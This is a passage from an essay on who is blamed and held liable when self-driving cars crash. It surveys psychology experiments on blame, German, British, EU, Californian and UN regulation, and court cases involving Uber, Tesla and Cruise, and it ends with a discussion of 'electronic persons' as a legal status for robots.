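The fourth and fifth studies had the same design, so the drop from 10.7 to 2.6 probably reflects who took part. Since American juries come from the general population, the smallest figure is the most relevant to the worry about juries. It is statistically reliable but easy to overstate. The finding that people blame whoever made the mistake is much stronger.

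People can still blame a supervising driver unfairly. In the study *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants separately rated a driver called Robyn, her "Robocar" and its manufacturer. The study found that people blame such drivers even for crashes the drivers can't reasonably avoid. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because that person absorbs blame that might otherwise reach the technology and its makers.

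Robyn's case is a good reason not to treat blame ratings as evidence of what anyone deserves. If she couldn't reasonably have avoided the crash, she doesn't meet the usual conditions for moral responsibility, however many people blame her. Similarly, if a driving system can't understand moral reasons, a blame rating of 76 doesn't change that.

### Blame for passengers

In the last row of the second study's table, participants gave the person a blame rating of 33 even though she was only a passenger. This may not mean much, because they gave the car or its company 36 when a person was driving an ordinary car alone. People seem to give some blame to almost anyone a researcher asks about.

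*Not in Control, but Liable?* offers a better comparison, between users of driverless cars and passengers in ordinary taxis. Participants held the users of driverless cars more responsible, whether the car was private or a robotaxi. The results were similar in China and South Korea, and whether or not the user was in the car during the crash. Participants expected these users to foresee what could happen if they used a driverless car, but didn't think they had more control than a taxi passenger.

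That expectation is hard to defend. A woman who takes a robotaxi knows it might crash, but she knows the same about a taxi with a driver, and if the robotaxi is safer, she has less reason to worry. The participants may have seen the car as partly the passenger's proxy because she chose to use it, or they may just have found driverless cars strange and thought that anyone who got into one was taking a chance.

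Other research suggests that control matters too. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that people hold humans less responsible as cars become more automated, partly because the humans seem to have less control. The two findings are compatible because a robotaxi passenger may get less blame than a driver but more than a taxi passenger.

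Experience with driverless cars could change these judgements. Awad and Levine collected their data between 2016 and 2019, when hardly anyone had ridden in one. Someone who takes a robotaxi to work every day may not expect to be blamed for its mistakes, just as a bus passenger doesn't expect to be blamed for the driver's. Researchers could test this by giving the same stories to regular riders and to people who have never used a robotaxi, but they don't seem to have done so.

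### Difficult situations and double standards

When a car drives itself, people might judge it more harshly than a human driver who makes the same mistake. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) tested this in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, in two studies with 198 and 317 participants. Each participant read several stories about mistakes by either human or machine drivers. Some situations were simple, some were complex, such as having to react in a split second, and some were novel, such as having to cross the centre line illegally to get past a stopped vehicle.

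Participants blamed machines more than human drivers in both novel and complex situations. Franklin and colleagues had expected this in complex situations, where a computer's speed should help, but thought people might excuse machines in novel ones, which are hard for software. Participants also blamed both humans and machines less when the situation was harder. In the second study, the average rating was about 73 for simple situations, 61 for novel ones and 47 for complex ones.

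Judging from the published test statistics, the difficulty of the situation accounted for about 28% of the variation in blame, and whether the driver was a human or a machine accounted for only about 2%. Franklin and colleagues suggest that even a small difference could grow as journalists and social networks repeat the majority's opinion, but their experiments didn't test this.

It isn't clear why participants blamed the machines more. They thought a mistake was more likely when a machine was driving, so they weren't blaming it for falling short of high expectations. They may have held machines to a higher standard even though they expected them to do worse.

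Other experiments haven't consistently found harsher judgements of machines. In Awad and Levine's second study, people blamed a car driving alone about as much as they blamed a person. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 participants in total and found that people blamed whoever broke a norm, whether human or machine. In the third study, the more people blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

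These participants seem to have judged cars much as they judge drivers, which suggests that they regarded the cars as agents, though people also make allowances for ordinary products. They would blame a bridge, or its builders, less if it collapsed in a hurricane than if it collapsed on a calm day, and nobody would infer from this that they regard the bridge as an agent.

People may apply a double standard when the driver has to choose whom to harm. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* compared human drivers with self-driving cars in these dilemmas and found that participants generally thought the humans' actions more permissible. One explanation is that people can imagine a driver's inner conflict more easily than a machine's. If so, people forgive drivers partly because the choice is hard for them, a reason that doesn't apply to planning software that compares scores.

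### The mind that people see in a car

If people blame cars because the cars seem to have minds, a carmaker could change how much blame its cars get by changing how they look and sound. The psychologists Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley studied this in *The Mind in the Machine* (2014). Their participants used a driving simulator set up as an ordinary car, a self-driving car, or a self-driving car with a woman's voice and the name Iris. In each drive, another driver caused a crash.

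Participants trusted Iris more than the nameless self-driving car and blamed her less for the crash. They seem to have considered her a more competent agent who had probably done what she could. The result might have been different if Iris had caused the crash, because people can also expect more of a driver they consider more capable.

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked more directly about agency and patiency. They recruited a sample of 975 Americans, representative by age, sex and ethnicity, and had each person rate some of 26 things, including 14 AI systems, on scales from 0 to 100. They measured moral agency by averaging two ratings: how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome.

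A Tesla with Full Self-Driving scored 55, the highest of any AI system and about the same as a chimpanzee. An adult human scored 94, a Roomba vacuum cleaner 23 and a dinner plate 9. Corporations also scored higher than the Tesla, so these participants would presumably consider the company a more suitable target for blame than the car.

The car's high moral agency score may partly reflect how dangerous it is. Cicero, an AI system that plays the board game Diplomacy, scored highest of the AI systems on planning and self-control but fairly low on moral agency. Unlike a car, Cicero can't hit anyone, and a participant who thinks it would be very wrong for a car to hit somebody may be thinking more about the victim than the car's abilities. The description also said that a human supervises the car, which makes its high score more surprising.

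Participants gave the car much less standing as a moral patient, rating it below an ant on how wrong it would be to harm it and how much moral concern it deserves. They also thought it had little capacity for pleasure or pain. Ladak and colleagues found that people gave more moral concern to the AI systems they thought had more capacity to feel. A robot puppy scored highest on moral patiency, so a robotaxi that made sounds of distress might score higher than a silent one.

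### Accepting a machine's decision

People can credit a car with some moral agency and still not want it to make moral decisions. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reported nine studies of this aversion, covering driving, law, medicine and war. Participants objected to machines making such decisions even when the results were good. They objected partly because they thought machines can't fully think or feel, which is similar to Véliz's reason for denying that algorithms are moral agents. Limiting the machine to giving advice reduced the aversion, but it was still hard to eliminate.

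If a regulator wants cars to act as society's proxies, the public might agree with its rule and still dislike having a machine apply it. But that aversion may depend on how researchers describe the decision. If people learned that a public body had set the weights after years of debate and the car only applied them, they might see a human decision and object less. An experiment could test this by describing the same swerve to some people as the car's decision and to others as the public body's.

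### Whether blaming the car means blaming its maker

A participant who rates a self-driving car's blame for a crash at 76 out of 100 could mean that the company is to blame, just as someone who says a washing machine ruined a shirt may well expect the manufacturer to pay for it. Awad and Levine asked some participants to rate the car and others to rate the company, and the ratings were similar. They note that this may be because participants who blamed the car had its makers in mind. But people could also give similar ratings while blaming the car and the company separately.

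A better test is to tell people that the machine can't be at fault and see whom they blame instead. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with 199 American mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* The cases involved generative AI rather than cars, including a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Each juror divided the fault in two cases among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system isn't a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

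At first, 36% of the jurors gave some fault to the AI. In the second round, some of that share went to the user or the victim in between 27% and 73% of these cases, depending on how the researchers calculated it. If the jurors had meant the company when they blamed the AI, all of that share should have gone to the company.

Suppose a juror first gives the company 40%, the AI 20%, the user 30% and the victim 10%. The second division depends on what the juror meant by blaming the AI:

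| | Company | User | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI" meant the company | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| The juror spreads the AI's share in proportion | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

If blame is spread proportionally and the court deducts the victim's share of the fault, the victim loses another 2.5% of the compensation. A juror could spread the blame this way by arithmetic, without deciding that the victim was more careless than before, so the higher estimate may exaggerate how many people changed their minds. But even the lower estimate suggests that some people who blame a machine don't just mean its maker.

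If people respond to cars in the same way, a retribution gap might not be obvious after a crash, because people who are told that the car can't be at fault may blame someone else. Nguyen and colleagues give some reason to fear that it will be the person who was hurt. They would then blame the removal worker for carrying a mirror across the road at dusk.

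## How the law decides who counts as the driver

Traffic law used to assume that every car had somebody driving it, so a police officer who stopped a speeding car always had someone to ticket. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Its members kept that requirement when driverless cars arrived, but since 2022 they have treated it as met while a car is using an automated driving system that complies with the relevant rules.

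In 2016 the American regulator NHTSA told Google that, for federal safety standards, it would interpret "driver" to mean the company's driving system. NHTSA had rules about such things as what a driver must be able to see behind the car, and it needed to decide how they applied to a Google design in which no human would drive. Its interpretation did not imply that the software had a conscience.

### The person at the wheel and the empty seat

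Countries disagree most about a person who sits at the wheel of a car that is driving itself and who may legally look away.

| | Someone at the wheel who may look away | A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | She is the driver, and after a crash she must show that she took proper care | There is no driver, and the car's keeper pays for injuries regardless of fault |
| Great Britain, once the 2024 Act is in force | She is the "user-in-charge" and generally commits no offence through the way the car drives | A licensed operator runs the car, and an authorised company answers to regulators for its driving |
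| California | She is the operator | Police can send a notice to the manufacturer |

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, reproduced in Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften*, whoever activates a conditionally automated system and uses it to control the car is a driver, even if she isn't steering. She may turn her attention away from the road, but she must take over immediately if the system prompts her to or if it is obvious that she should. Few people use such systems. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, reports that Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would stop offering these systems, which were expensive and sold poorly.

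In 2021, Germany created the role of technical supervisor for driverless cars. This is a person who can switch the car off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but doesn't have to watch it all the time. The supervisor is liable only for carelessly neglecting these duties. The car's keeper, normally the operating company in the case of a robotaxi, is liable even if it has done nothing wrong. Its only general defence is force majeure, which doesn't usually cover a fault in the car's automation.

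If the robotaxi had killed the removal worker in Hamburg, his family could therefore have claimed directly from the keeper's insurer without having to prove that anyone should have anticipated mirrors. The supervisor would probably have owed nothing, since nobody could have intervened remotely in a mistake that lasted a second.

Britain gives the person at the wheel of a self-driving car legal immunity, with exceptions. UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines this person, the "user-in-charge", as someone who is in position to control an authorised car but isn't controlling it. She can't rely on the immunity if she fails to respond to the car's request to take over within the time allowed. Each authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how it drives. The Act provides for civil sanctions and for suspending or withdrawing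 a company's authorisation. According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, injured people would claim from insurers, and the government could order a company that broke the rules to compensate road users, even for "annoyance".

Most of this is still a plan. The Act marks the part about users-in-charge as "prospective", and in February 2026 *Liability to Licensing*, by lawyers at Simmons & Simmons, still described secondary legislation as yet to come. According to an encyclopedia article, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government had meant the Act to operate from 2026 but postponed this to late 2027, so in December 2026 a British driver who takes her hands off the wheel still has no immunity.

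### A ticket for a car without a driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn, but they had nobody to ticket. From 1 July 2026, under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who sees an apparent violation may instead issue a notice to the manufacturer of the driving system.

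The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond to the notice, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles then investigates and decides what the company must fix. If the company can't fix the problem, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit (The Washington Times, 2026). Wheelfront, a motoring site, complained that the notice carries no fine.

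The complaint is understandable, but a fine the size of a traffic ticket would have little effect on a company as large as Waymo. An investigation that ends in a software correction could stop the whole fleet from making the same U-turn. Floridi and Sanders recommend a similar kind of correction without blame, although here the company has to answer the letter. How well this approach works will depend on how often the department uses its powers.

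California sends the notice to the manufacturer because the manufacturer can change the software. That is a good practical reason, but it doesn't show that the car is the manufacturer's moral proxy. Similarly, a council sends a parking fine to a car's registered keeper even if her brother parked it, and that doesn't mean he was acting on her behalf.

German and British law differ on who counts as the driver of a self-driving car. Suppose that in 2028 a woman in Cologne and a woman in Leeds are reading at the wheel of identical cars, which make the same mistake and injure a cyclist. Legally, the woman in Cologne is the driver and the woman in Leeds isn't. But the two women did exactly the same thing, so if either car was carrying out its user's moral decision, the other was too. A legislature can decide whom the police should prosecute, but it can't retroactively change whose decision the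 car carried out.

### The ban on weighing people by personal features

A legislature can, however, make part of the decision beforehand. Germany began to do this in 2016, when its transport minister appointed fourteen philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and others to an ethics commission. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced 20 rules. According to a summary by iMOVE Australia, a transport research centre, the rules say that a car must damage property rather than injure a person, and that in an unavoidable accident it may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. For *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, TUM interviewed one of the commission's members, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, under the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

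The commission was less clear about how the number of victims should count. It prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. A car that swerves into one person to save five offsets victims against one another and also reduces the number of injuries.

The 2021 amendments turned some of these rules into law. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the government's bill, required a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that:

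- aims to prevent and reduce harm;
- takes account of the importance of what is at stake when some harm is unavoidable, with human life as the highest priority;
- doesn't weigh people by personal features when it can't avoid endangering someone's life.

The parliament's research service describes the law in force in much the same terms. If engineers had raised the wall's severity weight to protect the fleet's bodywork, the empty robotaxi in the narrow street would have trouble meeting the second requirement, because it would have broken a cyclist's hip to avoid a repair bill.

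The wording of the German ban doesn't clearly rule out a personal ethics setting. The knob that Contissa and colleagues described weighs passengers against third parties, and being in a car isn't a personal feature in the way that age is. European Union law closes most of this gap. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers approval of fully automated vehicles, repeats the ban on personal characteristics. It also forbids cars from prioritizing the protection of people inside over that of people outside.

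An owner could therefore not use roughly half of the knob's range, the settings that give a passenger's life more weight than a stranger's. Equal weights would be allowed, and these two provisions don't rule out an altruistic setting, which would give the stranger's life more weight.

The EU rule currently has limited reach because a maker can register only 1,500 vehicles of each type a year under the scheme. Cars that park themselves are an exception, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared for them to be registered in unlimited numbers. The 2026 changes did not change the ban.

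More importantly, both provisions about whose life counts cover only emergencies. For driving in general, the EU regulation defines an unreasonable risk as an increase in the *overall* risk to occupants and other road users, compared with a human-driven car. A fleet that moved 20 centimetres towards cyclists could pass that test, because in the earlier example moving over doubled serious injuries to cyclists but slightly reduced the total. A regulator might still object under another requirement, such as the duty to keep an appropriate distance, but the ban on favouring passengers wouldn't obviously apply.

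The ban is also easier to apply to a planner with hand-written weights than to one that learned to drive from examples. An inspector can search a hand-written formula for a term that represents age. A network trained on human drivers might copy their habit of yielding more readily to some pedestrians than to others, though nobody wrote such a rule. An inspector would have to test the car's behaviour to find this habit, and it is unclear whether the maker would then have "provided for" a weighting. Slowing down near children because they move unpredictably would not be a breach, since it is a judgement about risk and the EU regulation requires makers to consider road users' vulnerability.

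These rules are better evidence that a car is society's proxy than any law that names its driver. An engineer in Munich may not program a car to save a child rather than a pensioner, and neither may the car's owner, even though many survey participants would prefer to save the child. On that point the car carries out a public decision. But the legislature has settled very little else, and the maker still chooses most of the numbers that determine who bears a risk.

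### What the United Nations rules leave to each country

In June 2026 a UN forum that sets vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), cars must drive at least as well as a competent human driver and record data relevant to safety. Manufacturers must have audited systems for managing safety and must monitor their cars on the road.

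The forum adopted the same rules under two agreements. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries in the 1958 agreement will accept cars approved in other member countries, but the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, doesn't require this. UN News reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the secretary of the UN working party behind them expected January 2027. The later date is more likely for the 1958 agreement, because its members have six months to object to a new regulation.

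It is hard to say how the standard of a competent driver would apply to the removal worker's case. The robotaxi's fleet might crash far less often than competent drivers do, yet a competent driver might have noticed him. A regulator that looked at the fleet's totals would be satisfied, but a court that judged this crash as it judges human drivers might not be.

These rules cover vehicles, so each country still decides who is responsible when a car drives badly. Another UN body, the *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025), has been working on the use of automated vehicles in traffic.

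### Crashes in court

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to supervise it. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. They also found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and that Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

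In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year, but in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years' supervised probation. Because of her plea, no jury decided whether she was guilty of homicide, and Uber's part in the death was never examined at a criminal trial. She resembles Elish's "moral crumple zone", since she was the only person convicted and had the least influence over the software. But unlike Robyn, the driver in the experiment who couldn't reasonably have avoided her crash, Vasquez was employed largely to watch the road.

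In 2025, a Florida jury divided responsibility for a 2019 crash. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV, killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside it, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

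Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault. The jury assigned him 67% of the responsibility and Tesla 33%. According to CBT News, Tesla's bill consisted of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums are a third of what the jury thought the losses were worth, about $129 million. The punitive damages fell on Tesla alone, so the party with the smaller share of the fault faced by far the larger penalty in court. (McGee had already settled with both families.)

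In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. A July brief described in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) urged the appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing in part that it would force carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. If the court removed only the punitive damages, Tesla would owe $42.6 million and the division of fault would stand. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla has settled at least four other Autopilot lawsuits since the verdict, so juries have had fewer chances to agree or disagree with it.

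The Florida case shows that a driver's negligence need not excuse the maker of a system he was supposed to supervise. It offers little guidance about a robotaxi, which has no driver to bear the 67% of the blame that fell to McGee. A court might assign all the blame to the company, but it could also find that the company had taken reasonable care and owed less than Tesla did.

The best-known criminal case involving a driverless car did not address who counts as the driver. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. Cruise later admitted that it had given federal regulators a report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine to avoid prosecution. The offence was the false report, so if Cruise had described the crash honestly, prosecutors would have needed a different legal theory to charge it. The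 agreement does not indicate what that theory might have been.

### Electronic persons

One proposal would have let a victim claim compensation from the robot itself. In a non-binding resolution of February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, as one long-term option, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the legal status of "electronic persons". These robots would be responsible for paying for any damage they caused.

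A robot wouldn't need a mind to be a legal person. Companies are legal persons that can own property and pay damages, and a month after the vote New Zealand made the Whanganui River one too. If a robot had its own insurance or fund, victims could claim from it when it had learned to do something nobody could have predicted. Parliament could have adopted the idea without believing that robots were moral agents or moral patients, just as New Zealand's legislators didn't have to believe that the river was morally responsible for anything.

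In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields objected to the proposal in an open letter. They thought that it overestimated what robots could do and that no existing kind of legal personality would suit a robot. A status modelled on human beings would give robots human rights, while one modelled on companies would require people behind the robot to represent and direct it.

A more practical objection is that manufacturers could use electronic persons to limit their liability. Suppose the robotaxi that killed the removal worker were a legal person with a fund of $1 million, and a court set compensation at $10 million. If only the car were liable, his family would go without $9 million of it. If the company had to pay the rest, the family could have claimed from the company in the first place. Personhood would help them only if there were no company or insurer to pursue,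 and Germany's rule that the keeper pays regardless of fault deals with that problem more simply. The European Parliament itself had abandoned the idea by October 2020, when it concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

In a speech to AI scientists on 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV called machines tools, not persons, and said they have no experiences and feel neither joy nor pain (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 2026). He warned that giving them rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing "a faceless entity".

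Whether a car can feel pain matters to whether it is a moral patient, but the warning about responsibility would apply either way. A sentient robotaxi with $1 million in its fund would be no better at compensating a bereaved family than a non-sentient one with the same fund, and making it the defendant would still draw attention away from the people who decided to release its software.

Leo XIV also said that decisions about human life must remain under effective, informed and responsible human control. His examples were watchlists, border databases and autonomous weapons. If he meant this to cover cars, a person would have to exercise that control when setting the car's rules, because a swerve happens too fast for anyone to supervise.

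His warning about faceless entities also applies beyond electronic personhood. An operator could put each robotaxi into a separate company that owned only that car and had almost no savings. If the company lacked adequate insurance, the removal worker's family would be suing a legal person much like the one the European Parliament imagined, even though no legislature had declared a car a person.
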